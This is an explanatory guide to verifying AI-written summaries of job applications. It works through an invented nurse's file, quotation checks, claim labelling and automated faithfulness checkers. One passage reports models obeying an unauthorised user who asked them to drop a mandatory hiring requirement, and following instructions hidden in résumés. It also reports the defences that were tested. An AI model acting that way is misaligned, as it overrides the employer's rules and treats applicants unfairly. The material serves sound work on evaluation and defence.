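Suppose the model claims that the nurse led a team of twelve and quotes "led a team of twelve nurses", but those words aren't in the résumé. A search for the quotation will find no match. *SEER* (2025), which asked models to find passages that express emotion, used a similar match to count invented quotations. For the worst small model, 16.3% of the quoted passages were not in the text.

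Software that checks quotations against the source has to allow for harmless differences. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that only 45% of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, matched the source character for character. Another 24% matched once the software ignored formatting.

Accepting near matches is riskier. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, found that small models often changed a few words of a quotation. Their software repaired such quotations by looking for a source passage with a word overlap of at least 0.7:

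overlap = number of different words in both passages ÷ number of different words in either.

"I have worked in intensive care" and "I haven't worked in intensive care" share five of their seven distinct words, an overlap of 0.71, so software that accepts near matches would accept a quotation that reverses the source's meaning. The repair is safe only if the software then displays the source's wording, as theirs does, and someone reads it.

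Exact matching can miss the same reversal if the quotation is short. "Worked in intensive care" is an unbroken part of "I haven't worked in intensive care". "Brought in the new records system" is a real quotation from the interview, but the nurse was talking about a manager. Allowing gaps makes it easier to distort the source. A referee's "As ward manager I would not recommend promotion yet" can become "As ward manager I would … recommend promotion". Software can reduce these risks by rejecting gaps and showing the whole sentence around each quotation, but it can't determine whether the sentence supports the claim.

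### How often real quotations fall short

Zhang and colleagues measured this gap with 14 models and 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes. The models had the relevant sections of clinical guidelines and had to attach a short verbatim quotation to every claim. An automated checker then judged whether the quotations alone supported each sentence in full. The table gives results for seven of the models, as percentages of sentences that made a clinical claim.

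| Model | Had a real quotation | Fully supported by its quotations | Supported after a search of the source | Fully supported, with a stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 93% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% | 31% |
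| GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 13% | 29% | 8% |

In most failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. In one, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation supported only the aspirin and the dose, not the starting date. A recruiter would face the same problem if the claim "charge nurse on a busy surgical ward" came with the quotation "charge nurse, night shift".

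When a sentence added details that its quotation didn't support, a second search usually found evidence for them in the sections the model had read, including in 316 of 345 cases with Claude Opus 5. These sentences were often sound, but a reader couldn't confirm them from the quotation and would have had to search the guideline.

Shorter sentences and a request for quotations that support every point both seem to help. Among sentences that Claude Opus 5 gave a quotation for, the quotation fully supported 59% of those under 25 words and 28% of those with 35 or more. The original prompt asked for a "short" passage, which may have encouraged the models to cut too much. When the prompt instead asked for a passage supporting every point, full support among sentences with a real quotation rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points, and quotations became about 27% longer. But GPT-4.1 mini produced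 fewer real quotations under this prompt, so its overall result got worse.

The percentages depend on the checker. The original checker agreed with each of two human annotators on about 90% of 70 cases, but a stricter one put full support for GPT-5.4's quoted sentences at 64% instead of 77%. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers generated the questions from the guidelines, so the answers were known to be there. Zhang and colleagues describe an audit by Wu and colleagues (2025) of medical answers that cited web pages. At least half of those answers were not fully supported.

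Yeginbergen and colleagues found that their two small models were better at naming the right document than at finding the right passage in it. The models also tended to leave out citations when answering yes-or-no questions. Many job requirements amount to yes-or-no questions, so a recruiting form should reject any "yes" without a quotation.

### Do quotations prevent errors?

Quotations clearly make some errors easier to find. The evidence is mixed on whether asking for quotations also makes the claims more accurate. Zhang and colleagues did not compare answers with quotations to answers without them.

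*VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that drafts an answer, selects evidence and checks whether the evidence supports each statement. Removing the check made the citations much worse but hardly changed how many answers were correct. In *C²-Cite* (2026), training a model on examples with citations made its answers less accurate than training it on the same material without citations.

*Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) reports that training on cited answers cut one model's hallucination rate from 0.078 to 0.010. But a smaller model avoided hallucinations without citing anything, by making fewer specific claims. An employer who saw only the lower error rate might not notice that the summaries had become vague.

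*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about medical records that drafts possible answers first, then uses them to look for evidence. Its developers report that this order helped it identify the right sentences. The danger of drafting first is that a model settles on "experienced supervisor" and then looks for words that fit. Having the model find quotations before it writes a finding might be safer.

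*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes how a model can recall an answer from training and then cite a document that happens to confirm it. The citation is correct, but the model didn't use the document to produce the answer. Even a well-chosen quotation therefore can't show that a rationale is faithful.

### Keeping the decision rule outside the model

A model can report a finding for each requirement and leave ordinary software to apply the employer's rule. The rule might shortlist applicants who meet every mandatory requirement and send any "not stated" finding to a recruiter. The employer can inspect the rule and change it for all applicants without running the model again. Roy and colleagues point out that if an employer doesn't specify what should happen when a mandatory qualification is missing, the model's interpretation determines how much the requirement counts.

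A rule written only in a prompt is also easy to override. When an unauthorised user asked the models to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate, they complied 65% of the time. Telling them who could change the rules cut this to 6%, and marking the user's text as separate from the instructions cut it to about 1%. The models also often followed instructions hidden in a résumé, and one kept doing so even when the prompt contained a warning and marked off the résumé's text.

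Software that applies a fixed rule doesn't respond to such requests, but the model's findings it relies on can still be wrong or manipulated. One hidden instruction was to accept related experience as meeting the requirements. Ordinary errors also add up. If a model correctly recognises each of three mandatory qualifications 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, about one in seven fully qualified applicants would fail.

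A fixed rule can also exclude someone with an unusual but equivalent career. An authorised manager may need to make an exception, and Roy and colleagues recommend recording the exception separately from the evidence. Waiving a requirement for the nurse doesn't mean the nurse meets it.

### A sample record for one requirement

The invented record below applies these choices to the nurse's supervisory experience. A summary would probably turn "2021 to 2023" into "two years", and the nurse would then fail a strict rule. But the dates don't include months, so they could cover anything from just over one year to three years.

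| Field | Entry | Who or what fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least three years' experience supervising staff; mandatory | Employer |
| Roles that count | Charge nurse, ward manager | Employer |
| Claim 1 | The nurse was a charge nurse from 2021 to 2023 | Model |
| Quotation 1 | "Charge nurse, night shift, 2021 to 2023" | Model |
| Document and page | Résumé, page 1 | Model |
| Quotation found on that page | Yes | Software |
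| Claim 2 | The nurse was acting ward manager for four months in 2022 | Model |
| Quotation 2 | "Acting ward manager for four months in 2022" | Model |
| Document and page | Résumé, page 1 | Model |
| Quotation found on that page | Yes | Software |
| Starting and finishing months as charge nurse | Not stated | Model |
| Total supervision | More than one year, at most three; claim 2 falls within the same period | Software |
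| Quotations support the claims | Not yet checked | Reviewer |
| Result under the employer's rule | Undecided; ask the nurse for the months | Software |
| Exception | None | Authorised manager |

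## Checking a summary claim by claim

Software can confirm that a quotation is in the nurse's résumé. A person still has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim, notice what the summary leaves out and find out whether the résumé is true. A reviewer can do this by hand in six steps:

1. Split the summary into claims.
2. Mark the claims that bear on the decision.
3. Find the passage in the source documents that comes closest to each claim.
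4. Label each claim supported, contradicted, overstated or not found.
5. Put the summary aside and list the facts in the source documents that matter to the decision. Then reread the summary and look for each one.
6. Compare the facts that matter most with a primary record.

People who judge a summary as a whole, which is quicker than checking each claim, tend to pass it if it is mostly right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections in which people had given each summary a single label. The usual rule is that one unsupported sentence should fail the whole summary. The researchers had five language models score each sentence separately, then compared the human labels with each summary's worst score and its average score. The labels matched the average more closely for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two. An annotator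 then reread 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had passed, and found that 61 were unsupported.

Reviewers are also more consistent when they judge smaller units. Doctors who rated whole summaries in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* agreed exactly only 26% to 47% of the time. In *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for judging long summaries, clause-by-clause judgements cut the standard deviation between annotators' scores from 18.5 to 6.8. Some of that gain comes from averaging, because random errors partly cancel out across many small judgements. Checking claims one by one seems to help software too. In *VERDI* (2026), Qi, Dantsev and Sun report that it raised the accuracy of one automated check at the job site Indeed from 80.5% to 88.1%.

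### An invented file

Suppose the hospital's posting, besides requiring a licence and three years of supervision, gives preference to candidates with a master's degree. The nurse has had an interview, and a model has written this summary from the résumé, the interview transcript and a reference letter:

> The nurse is licensed and has a master's degree in nursing leadership. They were a charge nurse on a night shift from 2021 to 2023, leading a team of twelve, and have been a staff nurse since 2023. They managed ward rotas, brought in a new records system, and trained the night staff to use it. The referee writes that the nurse handled two difficult handovers well last winter, calls the nurse a real asset to the team, and thinks the nurse could probably run a ward with some support. The nurse is available from March.

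The software recommends rejecting the nurse on the grounds that "2021 to 2023" is two years of supervision and the post requires three. The hospital's file also contains a transcript that the university sent directly. The model did not receive the transcript, so it is a primary record here rather than a source document.

### Splitting the summary into claims

The sentence "Brought in a new records system and trained the night staff to use it" contains two claims, and only the second is right, so any single label for the sentence would be partly wrong. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), three clinicians compared each of 13,290 statements about hospital stays with the patients' records. For AI-written text, they agreed on 88.5% of individual claims and 84.7% of whole sentences.

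Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also create errors. One AI-written sentence listed several tests and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The software that split the sentence paired a heart scan with an infection around the eyes, which a heart scan can't detect. Similarly, "worked as a charge nurse and a staff nurse at two hospitals" doesn't mean that the nurse held both posts at both hospitals.

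Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, note that a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California could eventually yield the claim that California exists. A practical rule is to split a sentence only where its parts could get different labels. "Charge nurse on a night shift from 2021 to 2023" can stay whole because one line of the résumé supports all of it. If the dates had been wrong, the reviewer would have separated them from the job title.

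Each claim should keep any context that could change its label, such as "last winter" in the referee's remark about handovers. Metropolitansky and Larson's software puts square brackets around words it infers from the context, which is a useful habit for people too. In "Trained the night staff [on the new records system]", the brackets show a second reviewer which part to question.

The hospital marks six claims as relevant to the decision: the licence, the master's degree, the charge nurse post, the team of twelve, the rotas and the referee's view on running a ward. In a long summary, the reviewer would start with these. With only 12 claims, all of them are worth checking, because the new records system may impress a manager even though the posting doesn't mention one.

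### Choosing a label

A claim is supported if the source documents back all of it, and contradicted if anything in them is inconsistent with it. It is overstated if they back only a weaker or narrower version, and not found if they neither back it nor rule it out.

| | Claim | Closest passage in the source documents | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds a nursing licence | Résumé: "Registered nurse, current licence" | Supported |
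| 2 | Has a master's degree in nursing leadership | Résumé: "MSc Nursing Leadership, 2020" | Supported |
| 3 | Was charge nurse on a night shift from 2021 to 2023 | Résumé: "Charge nurse, night shift, 2021 to 2023" | Supported |
| 4 | Led a team of twelve | None | Not found |
| 5 | Has been a staff nurse since 2023 | Résumé: "Staff nurse, 2023 to present" | Supported |
| 6 | Managed ward rotas | Résumé: "Helped the ward manager plan rotas" | Overstated |
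| 7 | Brought in a new records system | Interview: "My manager brought in the new records system" | Contradicted |
| 8 | Trained the night staff to use it | Interview: "and I trained the night staff" | Supported |
| 9 | The referee writes that the nurse handled two difficult handovers well last winter | Reference: "Handled two difficult handovers well last winter" | Supported |
| 10 | The referee calls the nurse a real asset to the team | Reference: "A real asset to the team" | Supported |
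| 11 | The referee thinks the nurse could probably run a ward with some support | Reference: "Could probably run a ward with some support" | Supported |
| 12 | Is available from March | Interview: "I could start in March" | Supported |

The source documents support 9 of the 12 claims, so the summary's precision is 75%.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) offers a simple test for doubtful cases. The reviewer first makes sure the claim is clear without the source, then puts "according to the résumé" in front of it and asks whether the result is accurate. "According to the résumé, the nurse managed ward rotas" fails this test. Under the paper's guidelines, a claim with misleading wording or missing context is not fully supported.

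Chung and colleagues put contradicted and partly supported claims under one label, while Zhang and colleagues gave them separate labels in their test of clinical quotations. Separate labels are more useful in hiring because the two kinds of claim need different corrections. The reviewer can reword the claim about rotas but has to delete the one about the records system. The reviewer may also want to ask the nurse about the team of twelve.

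Reviewers can easily confuse "contradicted" with "not found". *LLMpedia* (2026) compared an automated judge's labels with those of human experts and found the lowest agreement on refuted claims. People and software often differed over whether the evidence conflicted with a claim or just didn't mention it. The study's software therefore changes "refuted" to "insufficient" if its own explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention". A reviewer can apply the same rule to handwritten notes. The résumé doesn't give the size of the nurse's team, so the claim of a team of twelve is "not found", however unlikely it seems.

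Marking a claim "not found" also requires searching every document, which is slow. Annotators in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) spent more time locating evidence than on anything else. Chung and colleagues' clinicians spent 1,618 hours on about 39,900 labels, or 2.4 minutes per label. At that pace, checking the nurse's summary would take half an hour, though it may take less time because a job application is usually much shorter than a hospital record.

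### The hard calls

Some claims follow from a document without appearing in it. The nurse didn't say what the night staff were learning, but the sentence makes sense only if they were learning the new records system, so claim 8 is supported.

Other claims can be confirmed only with knowledge from outside the file. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an article said that a golfer wore a green jacket, and a model's summary said that the golfer had won the Masters Tournament. Only a reader who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket can confirm that. Of the 2,044 summary sentences they studied, the source article explicitly supported 61% and implicitly supported 13%, while another 9% needed outside knowledge. In hiring, the reviewer should write the outside fact beside the label so that someone else can dispute it. One such fact is whether a charge nurse supervises staff, which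 the hospital settled in advance by listing the roles that count.

Arithmetic can hide an assumption. Because the résumé gives no months, it doesn't support "two years of supervision", although that looks like simple subtraction.

The reviewer can test a paraphrase by asking whether the original could be true while the new wording is false. Someone can help plan rotas without managing them, so claim 6 fails. "Night-shift charge nurse" would pass as a paraphrase of "charge nurse, night shift".

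Vague praise is harder to check because no document could show that someone is "a real asset to the team". The file supports only the claim that the referee wrote it, so the summary should attribute the praise to the referee. Ding and colleagues instead allow a summary to state as fact what a clearly identified source is quoted as saying. That may suit news articles, but a referee is giving an opinion and may have reasons to be generous.

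A claim that combines several documents needs a supporting passage for each part. The résumé gives the years of the charge nurse post, and the interview gives the months, March 2021 to June 2023. The reviewer has to check that both refer to the same job, and has to count overlapping periods only once. If the documents disagree, the reviewer should record the conflict and raise it with the employer or the nurse, even if one document supports the claim.

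A gap in one document can also be ambiguous. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026) describes a patient whose letter listed vitamin D on admission but not at discharge. The model's summary listed vitamin D as "unchanged". Some clinicians considered this made up, while others accepted it.

### How far trained people agree

Chung and colleagues report 88.5% agreement among three clinicians, but most of the claims were plainly supported and so easy to agree on. Agreement was only 34% on claims that at least one clinician marked "not supported". This figure is bound to be low because it excludes every claim that all three accepted. But if it is an average over pairs of clinicians, as such figures usually are, a two-to-one split on every claim would give 33%, so all three must rarely have agreed that a claim was unsupported.

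Deschepper and colleagues found a similar pattern when 31 clinicians judged 30 summaries. Typically, about 84% of the clinicians gave the same answer on whether an item's content was right. When they also had to say what was wrong (missing, irrelevant or invented information), agreement was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The disagreement was partly due to vague instructions. The prompt had asked the model to "show temporary medication", and the clinicians disagreed about what that covered.

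Even specialists can miss errors when they work alone. The annotators for FaithBench, half of whom had published research on hallucinations, sometimes agreed no better than chance in their first round. After the annotators discussed the cases, Bao and colleagues measured agreement at 0.75 for clear cases and 0.58 with borderline ones included. The summaries were deliberately difficult, so reviewers should do better on ordinary files.

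Practice also helps annotators agree. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators decide which sentences contained a factual claim. The annotators' agreement rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the last.

An employer could reasonably ask reviewers to label a few old files together before they start, and have a second person check any unfavourable label on a claim that bears on the decision. Based on the evidence, reviewers have less reason to argue over whether a faulty claim is overstated or contradicted, as long as someone corrects it.

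### Looking for what is missing

Labels cover only what the summary contains, so they don't show what it left out. Chung and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method. In Deschepper and colleagues' study, missing information accounted for 15.6% of all answers about content and invented information for 3.1%.

The reviewer therefore has to go back to the source documents with the job posting at hand and without looking at the summary, because someone who has just read the summary is likely to look for the facts it contains. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries from neonatal intensive care, uses a similar approach. Clinicians chose the fields in advance, and a field counted as an omission if the record contained evidence for it but the summary did not.

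For each requirement, the reviewer looks for facts on both sides, including those that count against the nurse. This produces six:

| Fact that matters to the decision | Source document | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Current nursing licence | Résumé | Yes |
| Charge nurse at a hospital, March 2021 to June 2023 | Résumé and interview | Yes, without the months |
| Charge nurse at a care home for the 18 months before that | Interview | No |
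| Acting ward manager for four months in 2022 | Résumé | No |
| Master's degree in nursing leadership | Résumé | Yes |
| Could probably run a ward with some support | Reference | Yes |

Four of the six facts appear, so recall is 67%. The care-home post was easy to miss because the nurse's résumé lists only hospital jobs, and the nurse mentioned it once in the interview. The post determines the outcome because it adds 18 months of supervision to the 27 at the hospital, for a total of 45 months, or three years and nine months. The time as acting ward manager was part of the hospital post, so it doesn't add to the total, but it is the nurse's closest experience to the job.

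Recall depends on who writes the list. Another reviewer might leave out the acting post because it adds no time, or include the nurse's return to a staff post in 2023. If two people list the facts separately and then compare their lists, they will at least see where they disagree about what the job requires.

### Which facts have a primary record

The source documents can themselves be wrong, but only some of the facts in them have a primary record.

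| Fact | Primary record | What it usually leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Transcript or confirmation sent directly by the university | Whether the graduate has kept up the skills |
| Licence | The regulator's register | How well the person practises |
| Employment | The employer's personnel or payroll records | What the person did each day |
| Publication | The journal itself | How much each author contributed |

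In the invented case, the register confirms the nurse's licence, and the hospital and the care home confirm the charge nurse posts. The university's transcript, dated last month, shows a postgraduate diploma. The nurse passed the taught courses but did not complete the dissertation, so the university never awarded the master's degree. Claim 2 matches the résumé but is false, so 8 of the 12 claims now pass the check. Only three of the six claims that bear on the decision pass.

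A count of eight out of 12 doesn't mean that primary records confirm eight claims. No primary record shows what the referee really thinks or who trained the night staff. The hospital can telephone the referee or ask a former colleague, but it would get another person's recollection. An employer may also have closed, or may confirm only dates and job titles.

Removing the degree also shortens the list of relevant facts to five. The summary contains three of them, so its recall against the corrected list is 60%.

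A programme choosing between applicants can't settle some claims about publications in time. Freshman, Cortez and colleagues (2020), in *The Outcomes of “Submitted” Publications From Applicants to Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Programs*, had to search later for papers listed as "submitted" to learn whether any journal had published them. Ernst, Baratz and Fowler (2023), in *Characterization of Unpublished Manuscripts by Applicants to an Orthopedic Hand Surgery Fellowship*, looked at the related problem of applicants listing submitted manuscripts under the heading "Publications". The manuscript may well exist, so the right label for the claim is "overstated".

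A failed search doesn't prove that a publication is invented. In *The Presence of Predatory and Open Access Journal Publications*, two reviewers independently searched PubMed (the main index of medical papers), Web of Science and Google Scholar, then checked the journal's own website for anything they hadn't found. *Verified Research Productivity Among Matched Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applicants* reports an average of 5.5 PubMed papers per resident for 929 new residents, whereas a national report gives an average of 23.8 self-reported research items. Much of the difference is probably conference abstracts and talks, which PubMed generally doesn't cover.

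### How often applications are wrong

The best-documented figures come from American doctors applying for specialist training. In *Identifying inaccuracies on emergency medicine residency applications*, Katz, Shockley and colleagues (2005) checked 493 applications at nine programmes and found at least one inaccuracy in 56 of them (11.4%). Excluding harmless slips, such as a wrong page number, the figure was 9.8%. They checked only publications, advanced degrees and membership of an honour society, so the rate for whole applications could be higher.

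The results differed greatly by type of claim. All 47 claims of honour-society membership were correct. Of 51 advanced degrees, Katz and colleagues confirmed 22, found 7 to be wrong and could not verify the other 22, partly because some institutions' procedures prevented it. They reported errors in 41% of 256 claimed peer-reviewed publications. That figure probably overstates the share of false claims, since it includes 40 items they could not confirm, and they concede their database searches may have been inadequate.

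Newer figures vary just as much. *Research Verification in the Application Review Process for Orthopaedic Surgery Residency* (Vutukuri, White and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 review that found misstated research in nearly 20% of orthopaedic applications. It also describes one programme where the share of misrepresented citations fell from 20.6% in 2005–06 to 1.18% in 2016–17. Another programme reported 20.5% for 2017, but it counted applicants instead of citations and also counted papers listed in the wrong section. *Low Misrepresentation Rates of Scholarly Work in Otolaryngology-Head and Neck Surgery* (Alwani, Sandelski and colleagues, 2020) reports low rates among 321 applications in ear, nose and throat surgery.

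The researchers who recorded the fall to 1.18% suggested that it came from a change to the application form, which had begun to include each paper's PubMed identifier. They could not prove this, but the change is easy to copy. For example, asking for a licence number on a form makes it riskier to invent a licence, and also makes real licences quicker to confirm.

Few employers outside medicine publish such figures. Veremark (2026), which sells background checks, reports on 423,937 checks of 107,207 candidates. Education and employment checks found discrepancies in 15% to 21% of cases, and checks for gaps in a career history found them in 51.7%. A discrepancy can be as small as a wrong month, so these rates don't measure dishonesty. Veremark also benefits if employers worry about discrepancies.

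Many reviewers never check the source documents. In Vutukuri and colleagues' small survey, six of ten orthopaedic programme leaders said they did not verify applicants' research, although eight thought verification should be standard. Four of the ten expected checking to add between 31 minutes and an hour to each application. The nurse's hospital limited its work by consulting primary records only for the licence, the degree and the two supervisory posts.

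### How the recommendation changes

| Stage | What the hospital knows | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked summary | Apparently two years of supervision; a master's degree; led twelve people, managed rotas and brought in a records system | Reject |
| After labelling the claims | Apparently two years of supervision; a master's degree; helped with rotas and trained staff | Reject |
| After listing the relevant facts | 45 months of supervision, including four as acting ward manager; a master's degree | Consider, with preference for the degree |
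| After consulting primary records | Licence and 45 months of supervision confirmed; no master's degree | Consider, without preference |

Every false or exaggerated claim in the summary favoured the nurse, while both omissions hurt the nurse's case. If the hospital had stopped after labelling the claims, it would have removed the nurse's apparent strengths and rejected a qualified candidate with more confidence than before. The full check shows that the nurse should still be considered, but ranked behind any equally experienced candidate with a master's degree. The hospital should ask the nurse about the degree before deciding, because the transcript can't show whether the résumé reflects a misunderstanding about the award or a deliberate false claim.

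## What automated checkers can and cannot catch

Checking the nurse's 12-claim summary by hand could take half an hour, which is impractical for 200 applicants. An automated checker takes seconds. *Artificial Authority*, an overview of such tools in healthcare, describes a language model that graded summaries of patient records in 22 seconds each, compared with about 10 minutes for a physician. Which errors a checker misses depends on what it compares.

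### Models trained to match sentences with passages

The simplest checker is a model that takes a passage and a sentence and returns a score from 0 to 1 for how well the passage supports the sentence. Developers train it on pairs already labelled as supported or unsupported. HHEM, which Vectara built and used for its original leaderboard, and MiniCheck both work this way. Pairs labelled by people are scarce, so MiniCheck's developers had GPT-4 write unsupported examples, according to Tamber and colleagues.

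These models are small enough that an employer could run them on its own computers and keep applicants' files in-house. The open version of HHEM has 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and a large version of MiniCheck has 7 billion.

With a long file, the software usually works in four steps:

1. It cuts the source documents into passages.
2. It scores the claim against every passage.
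3. It keeps the highest score.
4. It flags the claim if that score is below a cut-off, such as 0.5.

Here is how that might look for three claims about the nurse, with invented scores:

| Claim | Best-matching passage | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained the night staff | "and I trained the night staff" | 0.96 | Pass |
| Managed ward rotas | "Helped the ward manager plan rotas" | 0.58 | Pass, wrongly |
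| Led a team of twelve | "Charge nurse, night shift, 2021 to 2023" | 0.08 | Flag |

Keeping the highest score makes sense because one good passage is enough to support most claims. It doesn't work for "45 months of supervision", which combines two jobs from different parts of the file. It also hides conflicts. If the résumé supports a claim and the interview contradicts it, the software keeps the résumé's higher score and passes the claim.

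### Splitting, searching and judging

Other checkers first split the text into claims. The template for this approach is FActScore, a 2023 system that breaks a generated biography into small facts, checks each one against Wikipedia and reports the text's precision, which is the share of those facts that Wikipedia supports.

VeriFact, the system that Chung and colleagues built for hospital records, replaces Wikipedia with the patient's own file:

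1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, splits the summary into claims.
2. The same model splits the patient's record into facts, which the software stores in a searchable database.
3. For each claim, the software retrieves the facts closest in meaning or wording, and another model ranks them by relevance.
4. Llama reads the claim beside those facts, with their dates and the type of note they came from. It returns "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", with an explanation.

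In the published example, the system split a summary into 30 claims and found 27 supported, two not supported and one not addressed. One unsupported claim was that doctors had intubated the patient because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the reason was a planned procedure.

VeriFact's best set-up matched the clinicians' final labels 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact therefore checks facts better than the average clinician. That is a generous reading, because they compared VeriFact with a majority label, which is less affected by individual mistakes, but compared the clinicians with each other. Most of the AI-written claims were also clearly supported, so VeriFact could score well overall and still miss many of the unsupported ones.

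Each step can introduce errors. If the model drops a claim when splitting the text, that claim is never checked. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) found that models differ widely at splitting clinical notes, with Gemini producing relevant and correct facts and Llama 3 producing fewer and less consistent ones. Splitting the text at full stops instead is risky with fragments and lists, which are common in résumés. When Chung and colleagues did this with doctors' notes, 19.8% of the pieces were not checkable statements. Having a model rephrase the text as simple claims reduced this to 0.4%.

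The search can also miss the right passage, or the passage may be in a document the checker doesn't have. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, the final release of their data, explain that the doctors who wrote the original summaries had seen notes and had conversations that the dataset lacks. More of the doctors' claims therefore appear unsupported. If a recruiter added something the nurse said on the phone, that claim would also appear unsupported.

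Some systems also correct the text. The system in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* rewrites any fact it flags as false and checks it again, up to three times. This saves work, but the rewriting stops once the text passes the check, and the text may still be wrong. If the checker wrongly flagged an accurate claim about an applicant, the system could rewrite it before anyone saw the original.

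### A language model as judge

A general-purpose model can check a whole summary from one prompt. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) gave models an article and a summary and asked for an explanation and the exact words of the first unsupported passage, or "none". For the nurse's summary, a good answer would quote "leading a team of twelve" and explain that no document gives the size of the team. Because the prompt asks only for the first error, the answer would leave out the later ones about the rotas and the records system. To find those too, an employer would need to ask for every error or submit one claim at a time.

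FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues developed, adds examples. Before the model judges a summary, it reads other summaries of the same article in which people have marked and explained the errors. On FaithBench, the collection of hard cases, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted content (81%) and passed 176 of 203 sound ones (87%). Averaging the two percentages gives its balanced accuracy:

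balanced accuracy = (share of bad texts flagged + share of sound texts passed) ÷ 2 = 84%.

A coin toss would score 50%. The same model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached at most 69% without the examples.

The improvement is large, but few employers could reproduce it in daily use. FaithJudge needs several human-labelled summaries of the same document, and a recruiter normally has one unlabelled summary per applicant. The method is better suited to comparing summarising tools on a fixed set of test files. Examples can also make grading worse, as *Artificial Authority* reports for GPT-4o and other models on clinical summaries.

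### Comparing several answers

Some checkers never look at the source document. They put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and group the answers by meaning. If the answers scatter, the model was probably guessing. A common measure of scatter is entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose a model summarises the nurse's file ten times and gives the size of the team as twelve four times, as eight three times and as "not stated" three times. The entropy is 1.57, and the checker flags the claim. Suppose all ten summaries then give "two years of supervision". The entropy is 0 and the checker passes the claim, although the nurse has 45 months. The model made the same mistake with "2021 to 2023" every time, so there was no disagreement to detect.

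Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this weakness with four small and mid-sized models. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers from the model all meant the same as its main answer. They estimated how often the entropy method gave a wrong answer a higher error score than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. The results were 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between runs and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. Results can fall below chance because self-consistent errors don't vary in meaning across the samples, while some correct answers do.

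Larger models made fewer errors that varied when the same question was repeated, but about as many that stayed the same, so using a larger model doesn't remove the problem. The questions covered trivia and science and came with no source document, so the rates may differ for summaries. But comparing a model's repeated answers can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

### Hard cases, true additions and long files

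FaithBench is hard because Bao and colleagues chose articles on which five checkers often disagreed. Its labels cover clearly "unwanted" content and two kinds of borderline case. "Benign" content is missing from the article, but a reader would accept it because it is true or reasonable. People might disagree about how to classify "questionable" content. Twelve checkers had balanced accuracies of 45% to 58% on FaithBench, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

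The choice of articles and the borderline labels partly explain these low scores. Bao and colleagues counted questionable cases as errors and benign ones as sound. When Tamber and colleagues excluded both and made some other changes to the scoring, GPT-4o's score with the same prompt rose from 56% to 63%. On three easier collections, its balanced accuracy with that prompt was 80% to 85%.

FaithJudge flagged 34 of 84 benign summaries and 38 of 67 questionable ones, so an employer can't predict whether a checker will flag such summaries. Benign additions may do more harm in hiring than in news. For example, a summary that reads "Charge nurse, responsible for training new staff" sounds reasonable but could credit the nurse with a duty that the file doesn't mention.

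Checkers have particular trouble with additions that are true. In *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) used software to add a short description to a name in correct news summaries. For example, "Belfast" became "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but not in the article, or "Belfast, a city in America", which is false. Language models then had to say whether each of 1,336 summaries contained a true addition, a false one or none, with roughly equal numbers of each.

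GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random answers. Letting it look up outside information raised the score only to 0.50. Qi and colleagues examined 30 mistakes it made when reasoning step by step. In 19, it reported no error because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the addition came from the article. The test is harder than ordinary checking because a model gets no credit for noticing a true addition if it labels it false. Still, a checker that treats true statements as if they were in the file would be poor at catching typical duties that a summary adds to a job title.

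Long files reduce accuracy too. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, NAACL 2025) combined eight collections of long documents with human labels. GPT-4o averaged 64.1% balanced accuracy and MiniCheck 63.3%. GPT-4o's accuracy varied widely between collections, from 52% on one collection of news to 80% on medical articles.

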